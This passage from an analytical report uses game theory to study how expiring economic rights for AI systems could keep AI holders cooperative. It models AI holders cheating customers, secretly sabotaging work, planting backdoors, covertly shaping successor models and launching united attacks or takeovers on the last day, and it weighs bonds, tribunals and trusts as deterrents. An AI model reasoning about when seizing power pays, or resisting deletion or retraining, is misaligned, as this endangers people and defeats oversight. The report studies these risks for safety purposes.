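Suppose a draw gives a 90% chance of renewal. If the legislature would repeal the rights after 5% of successful draws and restore them after half of the failed ones, the true chance of continuing is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. If political opinion turns against the rights and the chance of repeal rises to 40%, the true chance falls to 59%, which is too low to sustain cooperation with 1,000-round terms. AIs holding the rights would therefore pay more attention to opinion polls than to the published odds.

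A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo. But it would also prevent lawmakers from responding to what they had learned about AI systems, and the ability to respond was the main reason for making the rights temporary.

Someone would also have to run the draw, and both sides would have a strong incentive to cheat. A court, the legislature and a representative of the AI holders could each choose a secret number from 0 to 99. They would first publish encrypted versions, so that nobody could change a number later, then reveal the numbers and add them up. The rights would be renewed if the last two digits of the total were below 90. The draw is fair if at least one of the three picks at random and keeps its number secret until the reveal. However, the last participant to reveal can work out the result first and refuse to continue. The law would need a rule for that case, and any default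 would favour one side.

A fair draw would still be hard to justify to an AI holder that had kept every promise. The United States has used lotteries to choose draftees during the Vietnam War and to allot some immigrant visas, but those lotteries shared out a burden that only some people had to bear or a benefit that only some could have. Economic rights are not scarce in that sense, since renewing one holder's rights doesn't require ending another's.

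If AI systems have no interests that matter morally, the holder suffers no injustice, but its creditors and customers still lose money through no fault of their own. If AI systems do have such interests, the law would be taking an innocent party's livelihood, and perhaps its existence, to improve everyone else's incentives.

The lottery is also a poor substitute for the safety check that an expiry date was meant to force, because it does nothing to identify danger. With a 90% chance of renewal, it would end the rights in 10% of the cases where trade was going well and renew them in 90% of the cases where AI holders were quietly becoming too powerful.

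Random selection is easier to defend as a way of choosing when or where to inspect, as in Brazil's lottery for municipal audits. A legislature could likewise choose the dates of safety reviews at random and continue or end the rights based on the findings. An AI that held these rights would then have no known last round to plan for, and if it trusted the reviewers, it would expect a clean record to improve its chances of keeping them.

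## Do rolling terms and automatic extension do better?

Rolling terms and automatic extension both avoid a fixed countdown without using a lottery. Until someone gives notice, a rolling term always has the same time left. Automatic extension continues the rights unless someone acts to end them. People decide when the rights end under both designs, so an AI holder has to predict human decisions.

### The day notice arrives

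Once someone gives notice, both sides know the last day. In the goods game with daily trade and no court, five years' notice starts a game of 1,825 rounds. By strict backward induction, both sides cheat from the first day of the notice period and earn 1 a day instead of 3.

A long notice period doesn't help cooperation before notice either. A player expects 1,825 from the mutual cheating after notice whether or not it was honest before, so that amount cancels out of the comparison, as 18,250 would with fifty years' notice. Cooperation before notice therefore requires δ, here the chance that no notice arrives before the next round, to be at least 0.5, the same condition as for a random ending.

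The length of the term doesn't matter in the attack game either. If both sides keep their past earnings, they attack as soon as notice arrives and get 1,000 each. Peaceful trade before notice is therefore worth 3/(1 − δ) + 1,000, so in the pure model a rolling term prevents an attack worth 5,000 only if the chance of notice is at most 0.075% a day, or about 24% a year. (The limit for a daily lottery was 0.06% because that calculation included no payoffs after the rights ended.)

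### Who hears first

Humans would decide whether to give notice, so they would know about it before AI holders did. In the attack game, humans who had decided to end the rights would do best to attack before announcing it, while they still had the advantage of surprise. An AI holder that expected this would also expect to get nothing once humans had decided. The highest annual chance of notice it could tolerate would fall from 24% to about 20%.

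An AI holder would also watch for signs that humans are about to strike. Suppose it hears a rumour that they will strike tomorrow. If it keeps trading and the rumour is true, it earns 3 today and nothing more. If the rumour is false, trade goes on as before. The table shows how likely the rumour must be to be true before attacking first is the better choice.

| Usual chance of notice in a year | Expected value of continued trade | Chance that the rumour is true, above which attacking pays |
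|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109,000 | 95% |
| 5% | 21,300 | 77% |
| 10% | 10,400 | 52% |
| 15% | 6,700 | 26% |
| 20% | 4,900 | the holder attacks without any rumour |

A low chance of notice also protects against false alarms, because a holder with a long future has more to lose by acting on one.

A legislature could reduce its head start by publicly debating whether to give notice, but the debate would then serve as the notice. Customers would start to worry when a member introduced the bill, perhaps a year before it passed.

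### What a long notice period can buy

Notice periods become useful once courts or reputation support some of the trade. If a lawsuit takes nine months, five years' notice leaves four years and three months in which a cheated party can still sue in time. In that time, both sides can finish contracts, collect debts and sell equipment while the law still protects them.

A five-year rolling term could never support the computer loan described earlier, which takes at least 8.3 years to repay. With a ten-year rolling term, lenders could make the loan at any time until notice is given, rather than only in the first 20 months, as under a fixed ten-year sunset.

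A long notice period also leaves time to appeal or renegotiate, which makes the ending less certain. Suppose the legislature can withdraw its notice and restart the rolling term, and that the usual chance of notice is 5% a year. Trading on the last day is then better than attacking a peaceful partner if the chance of withdrawal is at least 23%. If it becomes clear a year before the end that the notice won't be withdrawn, cooperation unravels from that point.

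But a five-year notice period would also give AI holders that had given up on an appeal time to prepare an attack. And a nervous legislature might give notice at the first doubt, because it would have to wait so long for the rights to end.

### Thirty-five years' notice in New Zealand

New Zealand uses a much longer notice period for its state forests. In the 1980s the government wanted to sell the trees while Māori claims to the land were still unsettled. Under the *Crown Forest Assets Act 1989*, buyers of the trees received licences to use the land. The licences renew automatically every year, in some districts after an initial fixed term.

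The Waitangi Tribunal hears Māori claims against the Crown. If its recommendation to return a forest's land becomes final, ministers must give the licensee notice. The licence then ends 35 years after the following 30 September, or 35 years after the initial term ends if that term is still running. In effect, the licence has a rolling 35-year term.

During the notice period, the licensee's rights narrow to protecting, managing, harvesting and processing the trees that were standing when the period began. It must follow accepted forestry practice, and it hands back each area of land when it has finished there. Pines in New Zealand usually take less than 30 years to reach harvest, so even a company that planted the day before the period began can harvest those trees.

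A similar law for AI holders could base the notice period on the longest investment it is meant to protect. For the computer loan, that would be about nine years, including time to sue. During those years, AI holders could complete existing contracts but not sign new ones, so they would have less and less left to cheat on.

The Act also prevents anyone from exploiting the timing of notice. Ministers cannot threaten notice to extract a payment, because the Tribunal's recommendation determines whether they must give it. A licensee's conduct doesn't affect that recommendation either, so the threat of notice gives the licensee no reason to behave well.

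This stability disadvantages successful claimants. A licence binds the land's next owner, so Māori owners may have to wait 35 years to use all of their land. Many of the forests have now gone back to their owners, according to the Crown Forestry Rental Trust's *Crown Forests*. The arrangement has never been tested by an attack, because a forestry company that loses its licence cannot overthrow the government.

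### Renewal unless the legislature objects

Under the simplest kind of automatic extension, the rights renew every ten years unless the legislature votes to stop them. The Bank of England's charter worked similarly once its guaranteed years were over. For an AI holder, each renewal is uncertain, and its odds depend on politics. With daily trade, a ten-year term needs only about a 31% chance of renewal to prevent an early attack. Under default renewal, the chance should be well above that in calm times, because opponents have to find a majority and supporters can simply delay the vote.

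American tax law shows how a sunset can become almost a default renewal. Congress has passed many tax breaks for a year or two at a time and then renewed them in bundles known as tax extenders. *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions* (Sherlock 2022), a report for Congress, lists 20 such laws since 1988. Each expiry is meant to give lawmakers a chance to check whether a tax break works. Sherlock finds that regular renewal without systematic review undermines this purpose, and that recent packages have generally included all or nearly all of the expiring provisions.

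Congress also regularly lets these tax breaks lapse for a year or longer and then renews them retroactively, as Bloomberg Tax's *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026) reports. In February 2018, it revived a group of provisions that had expired at the end of 2016, but only through the end of 2017, so the extension had ended before it became law.

A U.S. tax credit for employers who hire people from disadvantaged groups, such as former prisoners and some veterans, expired at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025* (2026). Ten months later, more than 470 business groups were asking Congress to restore it retroactively from 1 January 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, Others Urge Congress to Extend the Work Opportunity Tax Credit* (2026).

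An employer can claim the money afterwards if renewal comes late, but a gap could be fatal for an AI holder. If the rights lapsed in January and Congress restored them retroactively in October, the owner could have retrained or deleted the system in March. Even a holder that expected renewal after a gap would therefore have to treat the gap as a possible end. Default renewal is much safer because the rights continue while the legislature debates.

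The weakness of letting a legislature vote on whether the rights continue is that an AI holder's own conduct may hardly affect the result. The legislature might end the rights because of an election, a budget dispute or a crime committed by another AI system. If a holder expects to lose its rights however well it behaves, the prospect of renewal gives it no reason to behave well.

### Renewal unless a tribunal finds misconduct

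The law could instead renew each holder's rights unless a tribunal found that that holder had broken specified rules. A holder confident of renewal would then have a good reason to stay peaceful, because another ten years of daily trade is worth 10,950, more than twice what it would gain by attacking on the last day of a term.

For less drastic offences, the incentive to be honest depends on how accurate the tribunal is. Suppose renewal is worth $40 million to a holder, and the holder could gain $10 million by secretly doing poor work. If the tribunal catches half of the holders that do this and wrongly convicts 5% of the honest ones, honesty raises the chance of renewal from 50% to 95%. That increase is worth $18 million, which is more than the holder would gain by cheating. If the tribunal wrongly convicts 30% of honest holders, honesty raises the chance of renewal by only 20 percentage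 points, which is worth $8 million, so the holder does better by cheating.

Demanding stronger proof would reduce false convictions but let more cheats keep their rights. To reduce both errors, the tribunal would need better evidence, such as logs of how AI holders use their computing power.

False findings are also dangerous after the verdict. If 1,000 honest holders come up for renewal and the tribunal wrongly convicts 2% of them, 20 honest holders learn that they are about to lose everything and have the same reason to attack as guilty ones. An appeal would give them a reason to wait, but it would also give the guilty ones time. During an appeal, the law could suspend the riskiest rights, such as the right to buy more computing power, and let the holder keep its savings.

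Humans might also find misconduct because they want the holder's savings. If a convicted holder's savings went to the company that owned it, the company would have a reason to accuse it. Paying the savings to the victims, and any surplus to a fund that neither the company nor the tribunal controls, would weaken that motive.

### Would humans carry out the threat?

Suppose the tribunal correctly finds a holder guilty, but ending that holder's rights would start a war. In the attack model, humans would get 1,000 from the war and 10,950 from another ten years of trade. They would do better to overlook any offence that reduced their payoff by less than 9,950, and AI holders could work that out. Selten's chain store had the same problem with its threat of a price war.

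The threat is more believable against one holder among many. If humans trade with 1,000 similar AI holders, they lose about a thousandth of that trade by ending one holder's rights, and they can probably contain that holder if it objects. The others keep their rights, so they have a reason to stay out of the fight. They would be less likely to stay out if all 1,000 were copies of the same model, since whatever the tribunal found in one copy would cast doubt on the rest.

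Smaller penalties are also easier to carry out. A tribunal could fine a holder, shorten its next term or suspend its right to hire other AI systems. Forethought discusses a similar approach to agreements between great powers, in which each side answers small violations with small retaliation. This works only if each side can observe the other's strength, both care enough about the future, and no single defection can be decisive. The last condition is the hardest to meet here, because a tribunal cannot penalise a first offence that destroys the tribunal itself.

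The law could also remove the discretion to forgive. New Zealand's law does this by requiring ministers to give notice once a recommendation is final. But a legislature that feared a war could still repeal the requirement, and would be more tempted to do so as AI holders became more powerful.

### The choice over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1995, governments had to choose between these designs for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members had promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers had promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty required a majority of its members to decide, 25 years after it came into force, whether to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period or for several.

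Bunn (1994), a former US arms negotiator who had worked on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), warned against a short fixed extension, such as two years, because countries unsure whether the treaty would still restrain their rivals afterwards might start planning their own weapons while it was in force. An expert quoted in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension and Prospects for the NPT 2026* (2025) calls a single fixed term "a death sentence for the treaty". Some non-aligned countries nevertheless wanted a short extension, to press the nuclear powers to accept a ban on nuclear tests.

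Indonesia and ten other countries proposed 25-year periods that would follow one another automatically unless a majority objected. Delegates called this a rolling extension, but in this report's terms it was automatic extension. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate said that permanent extension gave the nuclear powers "a carte blanche". He argued that the proposal would also have amounted to indefinite extension, but would have preserved a legal basis for judging whether those powers had kept their promises.

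The default mattered a great deal in this debate. Du Preez (2026) recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that non-aligned countries distinguished a "green light" version, in which the treaty continued unless a majority blocked it, from a "red light" version, in which each new period needed a majority vote. Under the red-light version, a deadlocked conference could have ended a treaty that nearly everyone wanted to keep. The Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation's *Issues at the 1995 NPT Conference* (1994) had also warned that miscalculation during the bargaining might lead to a short extension and then to the treaty's end.

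Supporters of permanence argued that countries needed to know the treaty would still protect them decades later. Du Preez, a South African delegate, says that Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, told officials the treaty was too important to risk on a limited extension. South Africa proposed making the treaty permanent and adding disarmament principles and stronger reviews.

Countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to give up their leverage, but they also doubted that they could use it. ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) describes the threat to leave or topple the treaty as something they "simultaneously wanted and feared". A legislature threatening rich AIs with the loss of their rights would be in a similar position, since carrying out the threat might hurt the legislature as much as the AIs.

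The conference adopted indefinite extension, the principles and the stronger reviews on 11 May 1995 without a vote. Whether most members preferred permanence is disputed. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, think a majority for it was clear by the first week, and 111 countries eventually sponsored a resolution for it. Du Preez doubts that all the sponsors would have voted that way and cites a survey of statements in which only 63 to 73 delegations favoured unconditional extension.

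### Reviews without an expiry date

The 1995 package is the best-known attempt to separate a scheduled review from a scheduled expiry. *Strengthening the Review Process for the Treaty* (United Nations, 1995) provided for members to keep meeting every five years to examine how the treaty was working. The treaty would continue even if they failed to agree.

The treaty's review conferences have often failed to reach agreement. Writing in March 2026, before that year's conference, du Preez noted that the previous two review cycles had ended without consensus and that members had forgotten or abandoned key promises from the 1990s. That supports Malaysia's warning about lost leverage. But the 1980 and 1990 reviews also ended without a final declaration, and the treaty still had an expiry date then, so permanence can't be the whole explanation.

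The same trade-off is harder for AI rights, because AI holders may grow more powerful while humans deliberate. If their wealth doubled every two years, it would grow almost sixfold over a five-year notice period and more than twentyfold over the nine years that would protect the computer loan. A notice period long enough to reassure lenders could leave humans unable to enforce the end of the rights when it came.

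An emergency power to suspend the rights immediately would help, but AI holders would have less trust in the notice period if the people who wanted to end the rights could also declare the emergency. An independent court would therefore have to confirm the danger within days, and the suspension would have to end if the court disagreed.

Supporters of stable rights can reply that a legislature can commit itself to reviewing the evidence without setting an expiry date. The law could require an independent audit every two years and a recorded vote on the findings within 90 days. The rights would continue if the vote did not take place. Congress did part of this in 2000, when it created a temporary tax credit for investment in poor areas and required its audit office to report on the results.

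An audit still has less effect when the benefit it examines has no expiry date. The tax credits for ethanol fuel, which began in 1978, expired after 2011. Auditors had found that the credits duplicated a rule that already required fuel companies to use biofuel. Congress could end the credits by doing nothing, but under automatic extension it would have had to repeal them over the objections of everyone who benefited.

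To make up for this, the law could let the auditor impose limited restrictions without waiting for a vote. For instance, it could freeze a holder's purchases of computing power until the holder explained where its existing computers were and what they were doing. The holder would keep its contracts and savings, so it would have much less reason to fight than if it faced losing all its rights.

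## Can a fixed date be made safe?

A legislature can keep a fixed date but change what each side stands to lose when that date arrives. A bond, a pension or a right to keep property can leave a party better off after the date if it stayed honest than if it cheated.

### Bonds and pensions

Suppose the buyer and the seller in the goods game each deposit a bond of 2.5 points with somebody they both trust. Each gets its bond back after the last round unless it has cheated a partner with a clean record. A player who cheats an honest partner in the last round gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, compared with 3 for being honest. If the partner cheats too, the player gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, compared with 0 for being honest. Honesty is better in both cases, and the same is true for any bond above 2 points.

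If the last round is safe, the unravelling never starts, because a player who cheated in round nine would lose both the bond and the partner's cooperation in round ten. The bond can stay the same size however long the game lasts, provided a victim may stop dealing with a cheat without losing its own bond. Both sides have to post a bond, since a customer without one would take the last delivery and not pay.

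In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed a similar bond for police officers and other officials who might take bribes. A new official pays an entry fee, earns interest on it through a higher salary, and gets it back as a pension after retiring with a clean record. The official therefore has as much to lose on the last day of work as on the first.

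Olken's *Corruption Lecture* gives a formula for how much an official must have at stake to deter bribery. If inspectors catch a bribe of *b* with probability *p*, and an official they catch loses both the bribe and the stake, the stake must be at least *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For a bribe of $50,000, that is $50,000 if inspectors catch half of all bribes, $200,000 if they catch a fifth, and $950,000 if they catch one in twenty. In theory, a huge stake makes inspection almost unnecessary. Olken says the practical limit is that a state that keeps the stakes it confiscates has a reason to dismiss honest officials. An AI holder's bond would likewise need protection from whoever stood to receive it.

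Employers can create a bond without asking for a deposit. Lang, an economist, describes Edward Lazear's 1979 argument that firms underpay workers at first and overpay them later. A worker caught shirking loses the job and the higher pay to come. Because an overpaid worker would never choose to leave, Lazear also used the argument to explain mandatory retirement. The fixed end date is part of this bargain, and a pension paid after it deters shirking on the last day. A customer could likewise hold back 5% of every payment to an AI holder and release the money after the expiry date. Lang thinks bonds must be costly in practice, because employers do watch for shirking, which they would not need to do if bonds were cheap.

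There is little direct evidence that the threat of losing a pension improves conduct. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* reports less misconduct in US states with stronger forfeiture laws, but calls this evidence "admittedly casual".

A bond also works only if somebody can prove the misconduct. Olken describes a road-building experiment in Indonesia in which some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly inspect their projects. In those villages, 19% of the spending went missing, compared with 28% elsewhere. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but it was mostly poor paperwork, which doesn't prove theft. In the goods game, a cheat keeps the extra 2 points even if caught, so a 50% chance of proof doubles the necessary bond to 4 points, and a 10% chance raises it to 20.

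Misconduct also takes time to discover. If a customer needs a year to discover that an AI holder skipped a security check, the customer must keep the bond for at least a year after the rights end. A backdoor into the customer's computers might take much longer to find.

### A bond against an attack

Deterring an attack takes a far larger bond. In Salib and Goldstein's main model, attacking on the last day yields 4,997 more than trading. If attackers keep their past earnings, the bond must exceed that amount, which is about four and a half years of earnings from daily trade.

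Even a bond of that size deters only an attacker who would lose it. AI holders that overthrew a government could take their bonds from the bank. Suppose a united attack by all AI holders has a 90% chance of success, winners recover their bonds, and losers end up with nothing. The bond would then have to exceed 44,970, or 41 years of earnings, to deter them. If success were certain, no bond would be large enough. Holding the money in another country would help only if the attackers could not reach that country either.

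Humans are even harder to bind, because they run the banks and courts that would hold their bond. They might agree to let the AI holders control something valuable that humans could not seize. For example, the AI holders could hand over encrypted vaccine designs and release the keys after the expiry date. If humans deleted the holders before the keys were released, they would lose the designs. Humans could check that the files were genuine by choosing one in ten at random and asking for those keys immediately.

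### Paying a creditor who can no longer sue

Somebody must return the bond to an AI holder after the holder has lost the right to sue for it. AI systems have no such right today, so proposals to pay them already face this problem.

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a foundation to which an AI company would give money earmarked for a particular AI system. Trustees would spend the money as that system wished, within limits on harm. The system might want computing time, a gift to a cause, or a chance to run copies of itself later. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans had better tools for finding out whether the system had secretly sabotaged its work. The system would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company.

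Nardo relies on ordinary contracts with people the AI systems choose. A contract normally binds only if both parties give something, so each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company. In return, the company promises to pay that person if the systems keep their side of the deal. The person can sue if the company refuses to pay, but no court would enforce the person's promise to spend the money as the systems ask. Nardo would therefore spread the deals over several people and countries.

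Spreading the money among several trustees guards against total loss. If an AI holder relies on one trustee who is 80% likely to honor the arrangement, it has a 20% chance of getting nothing. With five such trustees who decide independently, that chance falls to 0.03%, though the holder still loses a fifth of its money on average. Five trustees in the same country would give much less protection, because a national ban on paying AI systems would stop them all.

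The law can make a promise to an AI enforceable even if the AI cannot sue. US states let people leave money in trust for a pet, which also cannot sue. The trust document can name a person to enforce its terms, and if it names nobody, a court can appoint someone. A law on AI rights could provide for a similar enforcer, whose right to sue would continue after the expiry date.

How a trustee can help depends on what the AI holder wants. A system that cares only about discovering prime numbers would be satisfied if the trustee bought computers and used them to keep searching for primes, even if nobody ran the system again. But a system that wants to keep running needs its owner's cooperation as well as the trustee's money.

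Deals that both sides can check and complete within weeks require much less trust. An AI holder could report a security flaw, and its customer could confirm the flaw and pay the same day. But once the holder has been paid, that money gives it no reason to keep behaving well. Payment for a promise not to attack has to come later, because nobody can confirm that the holder kept the promise until the danger has passed. This means the payments that are easiest to trust are the least useful for preventing an attack on the last day.

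Researchers also know little about how much payment would influence an AI system. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment with Claude 3 Opus by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let the model object to tasks it disliked, and in some cases offered to give up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to put its objections to Fish.

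An AI system may also suspect that the offer is another test, since developers often put their models in invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies reserve a particular phrase for messages in which they promise to tell the truth, and block outsiders from using it. AI holders with legal rights could check the offer more easily, because they could hire a lawyer to inspect the trust and confirm that the money was there.

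### Letting the rights expire at different times

*Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) shows that people with limited careers can cooperate if their careers overlap and the organisation has no end. Anyone about to leave is working alongside others who still have something to lose.

Suppose three AI holders share a reputation for careful work. Each has three years of rights, and every year the oldest leaves and a new one joins. Careful work takes 2 points from the holder who does it and brings 1 point to each of the three, including that holder, because customers pay the whole group more. A holder therefore loses a net 1 point by being careful, whatever the others do.

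If all three holders' rights ended together, none of them would be careful in any year, by backward induction. With staggered dates, the two newer holders can both be careful if everyone expects that all care will stop once either of them shirks. Each holder earns nothing in its first two years, but collects 2 points in its last year from the work of the two newer holders. A holder that shirked in its second year would gain 1 point immediately and lose 2 points the following year.

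The oldest holder still shirks. If it worked carefully, the other two would gain 1 point each, so they could each give it 0.6 points to do so and still gain 0.4. A newer holder that refused to contribute would lose the others' cooperation for the rest of its term.

| Points earned by a holder | Nobody is careful | The newer two are careful | All are careful, and the newer two pay the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
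| First year | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second year | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Last year | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A new holder has the most to lose, which helps explain Cremer's finding that organisations may do best to give their youngest workers the hardest tasks. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved the much more general result that almost any mutually beneficial outcome is possible if the players' lives and the overlaps between them are long enough, even when a single round has only one equilibrium.

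These results hold only if new holders keep joining indefinitely. If the whole scheme must end in 2056, the last holder to join will have no newcomer to support it in its final year, and cooperation unravels back to the first group. Staggering lets a legislature set a fixed expiry date for each AI holder's rights, but not for AI rights as a whole.

### What happens when people leave one at a time

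*Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?* (Helland, Hovi and Monkerud, 2012) tested a similar arrangement with 80 Norwegian business students. In each round, three players decided whether to contribute to a shared project, and then the oldest player left. Contributing cost a player a net 40 units of the experiment's currency. In half of the groups, the other two players could vote to give the departing player a prize of 50 units, at no cost to themselves. Departing players contributed 15% of the time without prizes and 75% of the time with them.

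However, the players did not follow the model's logic. In the last two rounds, computer players took some of the places, and everyone knew that the computers would refuse a prize if anyone had cheated earlier. In groups where someone had cheated, 42% of departing players still contributed, compared with none in the groups without prizes. Helland and colleagues suspect that the prize made people think about cooperation. An AI holder that calculated its own gain might ignore such a cue.

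Staggered exits, even without other changes, seem to help people cooperate a little more. Duffy and Lafky (2015), in *Birth, death and public good provision*, compared groups of four that played together for twelve rounds with groups that replaced one member every three rounds. Contributions fell by about 2.9 percentage points for each round a player stayed when everyone left together, and by about 1.5 points when exits were staggered. Players in the staggered groups also gave more in their own last round. Overall, they contributed 26% of their money and the fixed groups 23%, a difference that could be due to chance. Selfish players would have given nothing either way, so the slower decline must come from something other than self-interest.

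*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tested Cremer's idea more directly by comparing pairs with overlapping membership, in which one member left at a time, with pairs in which both left together. It found "at best weak support" for the idea. Newcomers responded to how earlier members had behaved, but not enough to raise cooperation much.

Staggering the expiry dates may do more to prevent attacks than to improve work. Suppose the third of AI holders whose rights are about to end would have only a 10% chance of winning a war without the others. A bond of about 550, equal to six months of earnings from daily trade, would then be enough to deter them. Deterring a united attack would take a bond equal to 41 years of earnings. The smaller bond is enough only if the other two-thirds stay out of the fight.

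### Would copies and successors stand together?

An AI holder that wants something for the world may care what happens after its own rights expire. Suppose a younger copy of the prime-number system shares its goal and will have rights for five more years. The older copy then has a reason to stay honest to the end, because cheating might drive away the younger copy's customers. But the shared goal also gives the younger copy a reason to join an attack. If the copies have only self-regarding goals, such as their own savings or survival, neither has a reason to stay honest or join an attack for the other's sake.

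Newer models may have quite different goals from older ones. Redwood Research argues that if many goals are consistent with good performance in training, two misaligned models are unlikely to end up with the same ones. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between generations. An old model could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers failed to give it the goals they intended even though they could work openly.

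A legislature worried about attacks would therefore want each group of AI holders to come from a different model. Holders would then no longer be honest out of concern for a successor, but Cremer's mechanism does not need that concern, since the three holders in the example care only about their own points.

Different models might still defend one another's property. Better AI systems make older ones obsolete, so a system that expects to be weak one day has a reason to oppose seizing the property of the weak, including humans, in case stronger systems later do the same to it. This argument has the same structure and weakness as the three-holder example. A generation that expects no stronger successor gains nothing from a rule against such seizures. Newer systems could also respect the property of old AI systems and still take what belongs to humans, unless they thought that taking from humans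 would weaken the rule that protects AI systems.

### When a model retires before its rights expire

A company may retire a model years before the model's economic rights expire. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. A ten-year grant of rights could outlast five such models in a row. If the rights belong to the model, it can trade only until the company stops running it, on a date the company chooses.

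In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. After retiring Claude 3 Opus, it kept the model available to paying users.

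Such commitments make deferred pay more believable, because the model will still exist when the payment falls due, but they do not let a stored model keep trading. They are also a company's promises, and if the company fails, there may be nobody left to keep them. *Being honest with AIs* recommends saving records of what each model did as well as its weights, so that later investigators can work out what the model deserves.

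A legislature could go further and let an AI rights holder name a trustee to finish its contracts and look after its property once it is retired. Without such a rule, a company could end the holder's rights at any time by retiring the model, and the date in the statute would only be the latest those rights could end.

### Keeping what was earned before the date

A savings clause preserves rights and debts that arose before a law ended. A general clause in US federal law keeps liabilities incurred under a temporary statute in force after it expires, unless the statute says otherwise. This might preserve a customer's debt to an AI holder, but it would not clearly allow the holder to collect once it was no longer a legal person.

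Company law already deals with that problem. In Delaware, a company whose legal life has ended continues to exist for three more years so that it can sue, be sued, sell its property and pay its debts, but it may not carry on its business. The 1816 charter of the Second Bank of the United States allowed two years for the same purpose. Three years would be ample for AI holders if a lawsuit takes nine months, and a customer could no longer escape a debt by waiting for the rights to expire.

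The clause would need limits, because if it protected every contract made before the date, an AI holder could make the expiry meaningless by signing a fifty-year contract on the last day. The law could allow work on existing contracts for one more year and lawsuits over them for two years after that.

Property needs protection with no end date. If an AI holder's savings passed to its owner company three years after its rights expired, the dangerous day would only move from 2036 to 2039. The savings could instead go into a trust with an enforcer who can sue. All of the holder's savings would then act as a bond, without any deposit, because the holder could lose them by attacking.

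Humans would still be tempted to repeal the clause later, once they could seize the savings without losing any trade. The trust would be harder to seize if it also paid hospitals or pension funds, which would fight to keep it. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and a court would probably apply that rule more readily to a human trustee than to an AI system that had lost its legal personality.

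Letting AI holders keep their savings conflicts with one purpose of the expiry date, which was to stop them from becoming too powerful. To limit that power, the government could buy their largest computing centres at market price and pay the money into the trust, and the law could forbid trustees to spend it on weapons or unsupervised computing. But each restriction makes the money less useful to the holder, which weakens its reason to stay peaceful. If a holder valued restricted money at half its face value, it would need twice as much in savings to be equally deterred.

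If a holder wants to keep running, no amount of money in trust would make up for its deletion, so the savings clause would also have to stop the owner from deleting or retraining the system the day after its rights expired.
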